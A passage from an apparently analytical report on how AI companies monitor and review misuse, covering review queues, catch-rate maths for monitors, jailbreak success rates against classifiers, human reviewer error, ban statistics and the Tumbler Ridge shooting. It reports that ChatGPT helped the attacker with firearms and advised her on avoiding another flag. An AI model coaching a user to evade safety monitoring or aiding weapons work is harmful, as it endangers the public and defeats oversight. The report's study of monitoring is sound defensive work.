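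How fast a post spreads is a rough measure of preventable harm, because review can only protect people who have not seen the post yet. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) lists the time review takes as one of four reasons people see harmful posts.

An AI company has no equivalent of a view count, because most of the harm from misuse happens later and elsewhere, and the company may never hear of it. It can observe whether an account is still active, how fast the account is sending requests, and how far a task seems to have progressed. These are weaker signals than views, and a patient misuser would look less urgent than a careless one on all of them.

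Meta's systems may also remove a post automatically when they rate it nearly certain to break the rules, leaving the less certain posts to reviewers. The 2024 proposal for AI misuse instead sends people the most suspicious cases. The two policies may be similar in practice, because misuse is so rare that even the highest-scoring cases are often uncertain. In the example above, a typical case still flagged after both monitors has less than a one in ten chance of being real misuse.

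### When waiting helps

Some cases are easier to rank after a short wait. Gocmen and colleagues show this with an example in which one reviewer can check one post per period. Suppose that every post breaks the rules. A text post and a video arrive each period. The text post gets 2 views per period for five periods. The video gets 3 views in its first period, then has an even chance of getting no more views or 6 per period for the next four periods.

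The video has more views now (3, against 2 for the text) and more expected views in total (15, against 10). A rule based on either number sends every new video to the reviewer and leaves all the texts unread, which results in 10 harmful views per period. The reviewer can instead wait one period to see whether each video becomes popular. This allows 3 harmful views per video, but only half the videos then need a review, so the reviewer has time for half the texts and the total falls to 8 harmful views per period.

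Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a score that a platform could compute for each post:

probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, up to a cap)

The cap reflects the platform's option to review a post later if it takes off. The loss from waiting is therefore at most the harm done during the wait plus the value of the reviewer's time later. Without a cap, posts with a small chance of becoming hugely popular would crowd out the rest.

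The researchers simulated the rule using real view counts from YouTube videos and invented probabilities of violation, with reviewers able to check between 1% and 20% of the queue. The rule reduced harmful views by at least 3.6% compared with existing rules, or prevented the same number of harmful views with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. These figures don't come from live use on a platform, and some of the researchers work at Meta, whose current methods were among those compared.

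For an AI company, the argument supports waiting an hour to see what a mildly suspicious account does next, but not waiting on a pathogen case, where the harm done in the meantime could be very large.

### Thresholds, budgets and backlogs

A company also has to decide how far down the ranking to read. With a fixed threshold, reviewers read every case that scores above a set level. With a fixed daily budget, they read a set number of the highest-ranked cases, whatever the scores. In their Redwood Research proposal, Greenblatt and Shlegeris treat the two methods as equivalent. If misuse is rare and people can read 0.1% of queries, the company can set the monitor's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%.

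That is true on average, but traffic varies. Suppose a threshold produces 108 flags on an ordinary day and the reviewers can read 120. News of a disease outbreak then leads people to ask about viruses, and the number of flags doubles for ten days. The backlog grows by 96 a day, to 960 cases. After the surge, the reviewers clear only 12 more cases a day than arrive, so they need 80 days to catch up. If they read the oldest cases first, a case that arrives just after the surge waits eight days. If they read the newest first, the oldest cases wait almost three months, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would delete many cases before anyone read them.

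With a fixed budget of 120 cases a day, no backlog builds up because the company drops every case ranked below the top 120. During the surge it drops 96 cases a day, and if the ranking is good these are the ones that matter least. But reviewers read the same 120 cases a day whether nothing is wrong or a real wave of attacks is under way. A company could combine a normal daily budget with a high threshold above which somebody reads every case the same day, even if that means overtime.

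Lykouris and Weng propose a threshold that moves with the queue. In their model, an AI system first decides whether to keep or remove each post, and then whether to send it to a person as well. It sends the post to a person if

β × expected loss per period × lifetime ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

The expected loss is what the platform should expect to lose by relying on the AI's decision alone, and the lifetime is how long people will keep seeing the post. The number β sets how much delay the platform will accept in return for fewer mistakes. If a post's expected loss over its lifetime is 60 and β is 0.5, the post joins the queue as long as no more than 30 similar posts are waiting. If the expected loss is 10, it joins only if five or fewer are waiting. Minor cases therefore reach reviewers only when the queue is short.

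They tested this in a simulation where staffing repeatedly fell from nine reviewers to two. Losses stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark. Five rules that ignored queue length did much worse, including one that adjusted to the expected number of posts and reviewers. The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the platform knows how long each post will matter. The second assumption is particularly doubtful for AI misuse.

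*QUEST* (2021) describes using a simulator of Facebook's review queues to test which thresholds for its markets and queues make the best use of reviewers. Whether a post goes to a reviewer depends on its type, its views so far and its classifier score.

The queue also determines what the monitor can learn, because reviewers label only the cases that reach them. In another of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, one type of post was harmful 95% of the time, but the system started without this information. Another type always had the longer queue and took all the reviewers' time, so they never saw a post of the harmful type and the system got no labels to learn from. Lykouris and Weng's remedy is to put one example at the front of the queue when it is uncertain whether that type of post is harmful, with at most one such example waiting at a time.

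### Pausing accounts that wait for review

A delay in review does less harm if the user cannot do much in the meantime. Social networks sometimes show a flagged post to fewer people until someone has checked it, according to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020). An AI company can pause the user's account while the flag awaits review.

This moves the cost of a slow queue onto honest customers. In the example at the start of this section, about 100 of the 108 daily flags are false. If each comes from a different account and reviews take three days, about 300 honest accounts are on pause at any time. Pausing a flagged account is worthwhile if

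p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability of misuse, H is the harm that a misuser would do while waiting for review, and C is the cost of the pause to an honest customer. At a precision of 7.5%, H has to be more than about 12 times C. That is easy to accept for someone who asks about enhancing a virus and can wait until tomorrow, but harder for a business whose own customers would lose their service. If the company paused accounts after the first monitor alone, when only 0.09% of flags are correct, H would have to be about 1,100 times C.

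Greenblatt and Shlegeris would pause only users who have many queries waiting, which raises p. For moderate suspicion, they suggest a milder response: the company refuses the query or passes it to a less capable model that could not help much with a weapon. Because this inconveniences honest users so little, the threshold can be lower. People might review the most suspicious 0.2% of queries, while the company refuses or redirects the top 2%. But users find out immediately that a query has triggered the system, so a misuser can adjust and try again. The company would need to watch for repeated attempts and ban those accounts.

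### Catching one query out of many

The analysis so far has counted each interaction separately, but the 2024 proposal relies on reviewers needing to confirm only one of a plotter's many queries. A short calculation shows how large this advantage is.

Let r be the chance that any given harmful query reaches a reviewer who recognises it. The chance of missing one query is 1 − r. If each query is an independent draw, the chance of missing all n of them is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is

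1 − (1 − r)^n

Greenblatt and Shlegeris apply this to a biology service where people can review only 0.1% of queries. They assume that a plot takes 100 queries and that the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of missing them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company catches the plotter 99.4% of the time. The table gives the result for other values.

| Recall per query | 1 query | 10 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries |
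|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of catching a plotter depends as much on how many queries they need as on the monitor. If 10 good answers are enough to do serious damage, a monitor with the same 5% recall catches only 40% of plotters.

Delays in reviewing flags reduce the chance of stopping a plot. Suppose the plotter sends 20 queries a day and finishes after five days. If reviewers take two days to read a flag, only flags from the first 60 queries lead to a review in time, and the chance of stopping the plot drops from 99.4% to 95%. With a four-day delay, only flags from the first 20 queries are reviewed in time, and the chance drops to 64%. The company could avoid this loss by pausing an account as soon as the monitor flags a query, if it can accept pausing some honest users' accounts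 too.

A 99.4% chance of catching each plotter can also be too low if there are many of them. If 200 people try, the company should expect about one to succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris raise this objection themselves and answer it with the tripwire described earlier, a limit of three open FBI investigations. The company would catch enough plotters to know it had a problem long before 200 had tried.

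### When misses are not independent

All of these figures depend on the monitor's errors being independent from one query to the next. In practice, as with the account scores described earlier, a monitor that misses one of a person's queries will probably miss similar ones too.

Suppose the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each query from half of all misusers and never catches the other half. Average recall is still 5%. Over 100 queries, the company catches practically everyone in the first half, since 1 − 0.9^100 is more than 99.99%, and nobody in the second. Overall it catches about 50% of misusers instead of 99.4%, and the figure is still about 50% after 1,000 queries.

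This is an extreme case, but any variation in recall between misusers lowers the overall chance of catching them for a given average. If someone sends 100 queries, raising recall from 5% to 10% makes little difference because the company was already almost certain to catch them, but lowering it to zero means the monitor never will. In a milder example, the monitor flags 6% of queries from 80% of misusers and 1% of queries from the rest, which again averages 5%. If each misuser sends 100 queries, the company catches about 93% of them.

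Variation also weakens the tripwire. If the company catches half of 200 plotters, it will open many investigations and close the service. But if it catches two of only four plotters, the two investigations fall below the limit, and the company doesn't learn about the other two plotters.

Average recall per query is therefore the wrong thing to measure. Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose a better test, in which several different red teams each make about 50 varied queries. If every team faced the same 5% recall, the company would catch about 92% of the teams within 50 queries. If it could never catch half of them, it would catch only about 50%, even with the same average recall. A handful of teams might not reveal the difference, but a few dozen would if they were as varied as real misusers.

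Using several different monitors helps because a person whom one monitor always misses may still set off another. Reading a few randomly chosen queries from every user also helps, because every account then has some chance of being read.

### O'Gara's objection

Greenblatt first made the proposal in reply to a post by Aidan O'Gara, who had argued that monitors save money only if they can withstand deliberate deception. If a monitor could reliably clear 99% of queries as safe, the cost of human review would fall by 99%. But attacks on detection systems often succeeded in 50% to 100% of attempts, so relying on such monitors would cut costs only by letting more misuse through.

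Greenblatt replied that a company doesn't need a monitor that catches most harmful queries. Even if an attack gets past the monitor 95% of the time, the monitor would catch nearly everyone who needs 100 harmful queries. He also suspected that the success rates were high because researchers could keep retrying, which a misuser can't do if one confirmed attempt leads to a ban.

O'Gara agreed that this was true of the research he had cited, but pointed out that others had reached similar rates against commercial models with several layers of defence. As far as he knew, those models' developers did not ban people for trying, so nobody had tested that part of the plan. He thought monitors of the time could probably meet the required 5% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate. He still worried that attacks would improve, particularly on models that accept images as well as text, and might regularly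 succeed more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt was less concerned about images in biology, because a monitor can usually recognise a dangerous answer from the text alone.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Greenblatt's calculation still holds for an attack that works 95% of the time, but at 99% the company catches only 63% of plotters over 100 queries, and at 100% it catches none. The most important question is whether some people can find a method that works every time without being caught while they look for it. O'Gara noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. Anthropic has since published large red-team tests of its classifiers, but in the final one the testers made 198,000 attempts, far more than they could have made if they had lost their account after each confirmed jailbreak. The tests therefore measure how rarely an attack gets through, but not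 how many queries a determined person could send before a reviewer found them.

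## What human reviewers do with a flag

The calculations above count misuse as caught once a person reads it. But the reviewer still has to recognise it, and the company has to act on the finding. AI companies have published a fair amount about these steps, but much less about how often their reviewers get a case right.

### Microsoft's procedure

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Its documentation, in a version from July 2025, sets out what happens when a customer's traffic looks suspicious:

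1. Classifiers search prompts and responses for harmful text and images, and give what they find a severity level.
2. Another system scores the customer's pattern of use. The score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content, and with signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts.
3. Microsoft may select flagged material for a second check. By default an AI system, such as a language model, does this check.
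4. If the AI system is not confident enough about a complicated case, or is unavailable, a Microsoft employee may read the material and confirm or correct the verdict.
5. Once these reviews confirm enough abuse to cross a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or to fix the problem.
6. If the customer does nothing, or the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft may suspend or end their access.

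A Microsoft employee who wants to read a customer's prompts needs a manager's approval and a specially secured computer. Some customers with very sensitive data are exempt from human review, and Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate for them.

In the Redwood Research proposal, people read the most suspicious cases, but Microsoft's employees read the cases that are hardest for its AI reviewer to decide. Microsoft's approach uses human time where it is most likely to change the verdict, but it depends on the AI reviewer being unsure when it is wrong. Suppose the AI reviewer checks 1,000 flags, is confident about 900 of them, and gets 2% of those wrong. Then 18 mistakes never reach a person, and reading the other 100 flags would not reveal them.

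Some of the 18 will be discovered anyway, because a customer whom the AI reviewer wrongly accuses gets an email and can object. No email goes out when the reviewer wrongly clears a misuser, so nobody complains about those mistakes.

The chance to explain makes more sense for Azure than for a chatbot, because Azure's customers are often businesses whose users write the prompts. A company whose game includes an AI character may have one abusive player among thousands, and after a warning from Microsoft, the company can find and block that player. Warning a customer who was building a weapon would be a bad idea, which is presumably one reason for the exception for severe abuse.

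### How OpenAI's reviewers handle a case

Human review starts earlier at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), trained staff assess an account or conversation when an automated system flags it. They look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They then decide whether the user has broken the rules or may act violently, whether the case needs a more detailed review, or whether they can dismiss it as low risk.

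If a user's offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close all of that person's accounts at once and stop them from opening new ones. Most cases end there, but some go to investigators, who rate the overall risk against structured criteria with advice from mental health and behavioural experts. These investigations can lead to a report to the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI gives no figures on how many do or how many succeed. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a privacy lawsuit over the review process.

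OpenAI has recently added milder sanctions. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Users flagged for trying to get sexual material involving children lose access for 24 hours and see a warning that points them to specialist help (Kumari, *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*). Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the police.

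The same announcement described OpenAI's new image classifier, which gives each picture a risk score that reviewers use to decide what to look at first. In early internal tests, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as the existing system. If the old system sent reviewers 1,000 images and 200 of them were abusive, the new one would send 520 with roughly the same 200 among them, raising the share of abusive images from 20% to 38%. Besides saving time, this could make reviewers more accurate, because people are worse at spotting things they seldom see.

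### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. The table uses its *Platform Security* (2025) for 2024, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) for early 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) for the latest half-year. The appeals and reversals for late 2025 are Anthropic's figures as reported by No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans.

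| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The number of bans grew nearly eightfold in half a year, but misuse may not have grown at the same rate. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban. The totals do not separate these reasons, so someone who tried to get help with malware and someone who signed up from an unsupported country each count as one ban.

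People cannot have studied most of these cases closely. The latest total is about 63,000 bans a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 650 people working full time, every day of the week. Software presumably decides most of them, and a person may first look at many of these cases only when the banned user appeals. About 2,200 appeals arrive each day, which a team of around 50 could handle at ten minutes each.

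The share of appeals that succeed roughly tripled. The company may have banned more people by mistake, or its staff may have become more willing to reverse bans. A change in who gets banned could also explain the increase, because a wrong guess about someone's location is probably easier to disprove than a suspicion about their intentions.

The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of all bans, but this may understate the error rate, because most banned users never appeal and some of them may have done nothing wrong. If wrongful bans were as common among users who didn't appeal as among those who did, there would be about 1.2 million in six months. The true number is probably well below that, since people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal, but the published totals leave a very wide range of possible numbers.

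Appeals can show that a reviewer punished a harmless user, but not that a reviewer dismissed a real case of misuse, because the misuser has no reason to appeal.

### How often people miss what they are looking for

The best-known evidence on rare targets comes from experiments with pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for a tool in images of overlapping objects, a task similar to checking luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything get used to deciding quickly that nothing is there.

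Training does not remove the effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in what the radiologists saw each day. Radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. They missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session.

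In the previous section's invented queue, 7.5% of flags were real, close to the one-in-ten condition in the first experiment. If reviewers missed 16% of the real cases they saw, they would find 6.8 of the day's ten cases instead of 8.1. The actual loss could be smaller, because reviewers spend minutes on a conversation rather than seconds on a picture, or larger, because a conversation is more ambiguous than a picture of a hammer.

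The monitor's assessment can also mislead reviewers through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement would have been better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked, and showed them a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

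When a monitor explains its verdict, a fluent explanation may persuade the reviewer to agree even if the verdict is wrong. In at least some cases, the company could hide the explanation until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion, then measure how often reviewers change their minds after reading it.

Because real cases are rare, most flags are false, and reviewers learn to dismiss them. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated verdict, instead leads reviewers to confirm flags. These biases can't be counted on to cancel out, because a reviewer may wrongly confirm false flags that come with a confident explanation and wrongly dismiss real cases that the monitor flagged with low confidence.

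### Test cases and second readers

A company can measure its reviewers' recall by planting test cases in the queue. Staff write or select conversations whose correct verdict they know, mix them in with the real flags and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into luggage scans. If a team catches 42 of 60 planted cases, its recall on them is 70%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Sixty cases are enough to reveal a serious problem, but far too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches 75% from one who catches 80%.

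Planting test cases among the flags also makes misuse less rare in what reviewers see. Adding 12 test cases to the 108 daily flags raises the share of cases showing misuse, real or invented, from 7.5% to about 17%. The test cases take up a tenth of the reviewers' time. Reviewers also need to be told soon afterwards which cases were tests, so that they learn from them and nobody reports an invented person to the police.

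Feedback seems to matter a good deal. In later experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare things see just as well but demand more evidence before they say yes. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short practice periods with many targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted when the volunteers returned to searching for rare targets without feedback. This suggests giving reviewers at an AI company a short daily session of test cases, with the answers given straight away. Because the practice leads people to demand less evidence, the company should expect some extra false alarms.

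Test cases measure only how well reviewers recognise the kinds of misuse the company already knows about, because somebody has to think of them. An experienced reviewer may also learn to spot a staged conversation.

Another remedy is to have two people read each case. If each misses 30% of real cases and they make their mistakes independently, both miss only 9%. In practice they will often find the same cases hard, so the gain is smaller. If one vote is enough to confirm misuse, false alarms also rise. Two readers who each wrongly confirm 5% of harmless cases would together confirm nearly 10%. A third reader can settle disagreements, but that takes even more time.

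Breast screening programmes in much of Europe have long had two radiologists read each mammogram. A large Swedish trial called MASAI tested using an AI system to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The system scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read those with low or medium scores and two read those with the highest. In the first results from about 80,000 women, which Lång and colleagues published in 2023, this cut the number of readings by 44% compared with double reading. Radiologists using the AI system found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5 under the standard method, and called back about the same share of healthy women.

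A company that reviews AI use could do the same, with one reader for most flags and two for those where a mistake would do the most harm. An appeal already provides a second reading, but only when the first reviewer decided against the user. To catch serious flags that the first reader wrongly dismissed, the company would have to send some of the dismissed ones to a second reader, ideally without revealing the first verdict.

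### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police. An automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to lawsuits described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Staff debated the flag, and the lawsuits claim that the company's leaders overruled the safety team's recommendation to refer the case to the police.

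She soon started using a second account, and kept it until the attack. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based on parts of her chat history and on unnamed sources, reports that between June 2025 and February 2026 she repeatedly talked with ChatGPT about building and using firearms. She also discussed explosives, suicide and imagined mass shootings. ChatGPT sometimes refused and sometimes helped, and it advised her on avoiding another flag.

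On 10 February 2026 she killed two members of her family at home and then six people at the local secondary school, five of them pupils, before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The Wall Street Journal revealed the earlier flag 11 days later, and OpenAI then disclosed the second account. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

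### When to call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's test for a referral required a threat to be both credible and imminent. The attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who had known it would happen might have had to conclude that it was not imminent.

OpenAI has since loosened its test for referring cases. It still refers those that show an "imminent and credible risk", but its criteria now allow for a user who never discusses the target, means or timing of an attack in ChatGPT. O'Leary said that OpenAI would report the same account today, which suggests that the change is substantial. It is harder to tell how far the new rule extends, because reviewers now have to infer a danger that the user has not stated.

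Reviewers have serious reasons to be cautious about reporting users to the police. People talk to ChatGPT about violence because they are writing a novel, following the news, frightened or angry. OpenAI argues that it has to weigh safety against privacy and other civil liberties. A mistaken report can bring armed police to the home of somebody who was only venting or was already in a mental health crisis. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, has warned about false positives. Attackers are so rare that even a careful rule would produce mostly false positives.

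Suppose, for example, that a certain kind of conversation means a 1% chance that the user will kill eight people, and that a police visit would prevent one in five such attacks. Each report would then save 0.016 lives on average, or one life for about every 62 reports, and nearly all of the visits would be to harmless people. Someone who thinks saving a life justifies that many unnecessary visits should want reports at a probability of 1%. Requiring the threat to be "credible and imminent" would probably exclude most such cases. Someone who thinks the police would prevent fewer than one attack in 50 would expect more than ten times as many visits per life saved, and might well prefer that stricter rule.

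OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin. That is more than two a day, or about one for every five million users. To judge whether the new threshold is right, one would also need to know how many referrals uncovered a real danger and how many attackers the company failed to report. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026 with data and anonymised examples, and further editions every six months.

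Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. US law requires companies to report this material when they become aware of it, and much of it takes little judgement to identify. In more than four fifths of Anthropic's reports, software had matched a file to one that investigators already knew. Threats of violence can't be matched to known files in this way, so the decision to report one depends much more on the reviewer and the company's chosen rule.

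### The lawsuits

Relatives and victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and 30 more plaintiffs joined them in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had left mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). OpenAI has asked the Californian court to dismiss the victims' claims. It argues that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and the courts know the local law on policing, guns and mental health care (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)).

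The province and the local school district filed their own claim in California on 21 September. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and selling a defective product, and want it to pay for a new school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province has since changed government. In November the departing attorney general asked the incoming premier to confirm he would continue the case, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

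The negligence claim is about what the company should do with what its reviewers find. If courts hold that a company must warn the police about users it has already judged dangerous, they will in effect set part of the referral threshold. They could also give companies a reason to look less closely, since a company that never reads a conversation cannot have ignored its staff's advice about it. The product claim is about ChatGPT's answers and would stand even if nobody had flagged the account.

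Outsiders have had little direct evidence. OpenAI refused to show the conversations to provincial officials and went to court to challenge a privacy regulator's order for records, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It also asked the California court to keep the chats in the lawsuits sealed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of that request. She ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly by 8 December with only one name and any instructions for making weapons redacted. She also gave them more time to propose redactions to the full logs, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

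### Which step failed

The monitor and the people who read its flag both performed well on the first account. The decision not to call the police is harder to judge. OpenAI maintains that the conversations did not meet its threshold. But Global News relays a September report by Mother Jones that the company had banned the account over a discussion of an attack on a well-known shopping mall. If that report is accurate, the user had named a possible target, and the case for calling the threat credible was stronger than OpenAI's description suggests. The full logs should help settle this.

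It is also unclear who made the decision. The lawsuits claim that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, made it and that the company was protecting its reputation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and denies that the investigators report to him in any way (The Straits Times). This matters because human review is a weaker safeguard if executives with other concerns can overrule the reviewers.

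Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The province asserts in its lawsuit that one phone call to the police could have prevented it. Officers might have found weapons, or alerted the people treating her, since she had a history of psychiatric hospital stays. They might also have left after the teenager told them she had been making things up. She also discussed violence outside ChatGPT. US prosecutors allege that a person in Washington State advised and funded her during the last six months and talked with her daily on Discord, a messaging service. That person has pleaded not guilty.

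The clearest failure came after the ban. OpenAI had judged this user too dangerous to keep as a customer, but she soon returned and talked about weapons for months. OpenAI's public statements don't make clear whether the monitor flagged any of these later conversations. If it did, nobody connected them with the account that reviewers had already debated. A reviewer who saw both would have had a much stronger case for calling the police than reviewers had in June.

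A ban without a referral is risky whenever users can easily open a new account. It ends the conversations the company was watching, and if the user comes back under another name, reviewers lose the history that made the case worrying. The Redwood Research proposal includes a police report and an identity check to guard against this, but OpenAI used neither in this case.

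## What random audits reveal that flagging misses

OpenAI learned of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after her name became public. A company that reviews only flagged interactions will usually learn what its monitor missed the same way, from outside sources and after the harm has occurred. Random audits give it a chance to find these misses earlier.

### Learning only from flagged cases

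Researchers call the underlying problem selective labelling, which means that whether anyone learns the truth about a case depends on an earlier decision about it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers have known about a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. A hospital that gives the definitive test only to patients who look ill cannot tell how many ill patients it sent home. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation and financial auditing among the other fields with selective labelling.

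An AI monitor's training labels are the reviewers' verdicts. Suppose a monitor recognises scam emails in English but not in Welsh. Reviewers who see only flagged emails will see plenty of English scams and no Welsh ones, so retraining the monitor on their verdicts improves its detection of English scams only. Its detection of Welsh scams may even get worse, because a developer might add unflagged interactions, which are plentiful, to the training data as examples of harmless use. The missed Welsh scams would then be labelled harmless, which would train the monitor to ignore them. Precision would probably still rise, so the company's statistics would look better.

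Statistical corrections mostly work by giving extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), bias remains if the choice of cases depended on something nobody recorded, such as a doctor's impression of a patient. An AI company has less trouble with this because it stores the score behind each flag. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when everything that influenced the choice was recorded. A strict flagging threshold is an extreme case. If nobody reads interactions that score below 0.8, there are no labelled low-scoring cases to give extra weight to, so the company has to read and label some.

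### Estimating what the monitor missed

In the first invented example in this report, a monitor flagged 1,079 of 100,000 interactions. Eighty of the flags were misuse, and another 20 cases were among the 98,921 interactions it did not flag. Suppose that reviewers read all the flags plus 10,000 unflagged interactions chosen at random, and find two cases of misuse in the random sample. The company can then estimate three things:

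- Missed cases: 2 ÷ 10,000 × 98,921, or about 20.
- Base rate: (80 + 20) ÷ 100,000, or 0.1%.
- Recall: 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%.

These happen to be the true values, but the sample could easily have contained no cases of misuse, or five. With two found, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 2 to 71, so recall could be anywhere from 53% to 97%. Reading 10,000 interactions at 30 seconds each takes one person more than ten working days. That is a lot of work for such a wide range, but the two missed cases are useful in themselves, because developers can see what the monitor got wrong and look for similar cases.

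Reviewers' mistakes can also make the monitor's recall look higher than it is. People miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rarer, and misuse is far rarer in the random sample than among the flags. If true recall is 80%, and reviewers overlook 30% of the misuse among the flags and 60% in the random sample, the company will estimate recall at about 88%. If they overlook 30% in both, the estimate of recall stays at 80% on average, and only the estimated base rate is too low.

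### When the sample contains no misuse

Random samples of real traffic will often contain no serious misuse at all. The company can still calculate how much there might be. If a share p of all interactions is misuse, the chance that n random readings are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. A cautious upper limit for p is the value at which an empty sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

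Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers read 10,000 random interactions and find no misuse, the company can be 95% confident that misuse makes up less than about 0.03% of interactions, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. On a service with 10 million interactions a day, that still allows for up to about 3,000 cases daily.

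In the earlier example, a service this size had ten cases a day, and reviewers who found none in a sample of 10,000 interactions couldn't tell whether there were ten a day or 3,000. To bring the upper limit down to ten, they would have to read 3 million interactions and find no cases. A team of about ten could do this in 300 days, but the result would be an average over that whole period, and a single plot that lasted a week would barely affect it.

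Random audits are much better at revealing common misses than rare ones. If a new kind of scam made up 0.1% of traffic and the monitor missed it, reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen interactions would find about ten examples, enough to show the company that it had a problem.

### A formula from audits of AI providers

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula for a different purpose. Its system audits AI providers rather than users, checking whether a company that charges for a particular model runs that model or saves money by running a smaller one or a version that uses less precise arithmetic. The auditor sends a request while posing as an ordinary customer, then asks the provider to prove how it computed the response. In the paper's tests, producing a proof took 400 to 900 times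 as long as producing the response, so the auditor can check only a small share of the traffic.

The number of checks the auditor needs is

N = log η ÷ log(1 − α × d)

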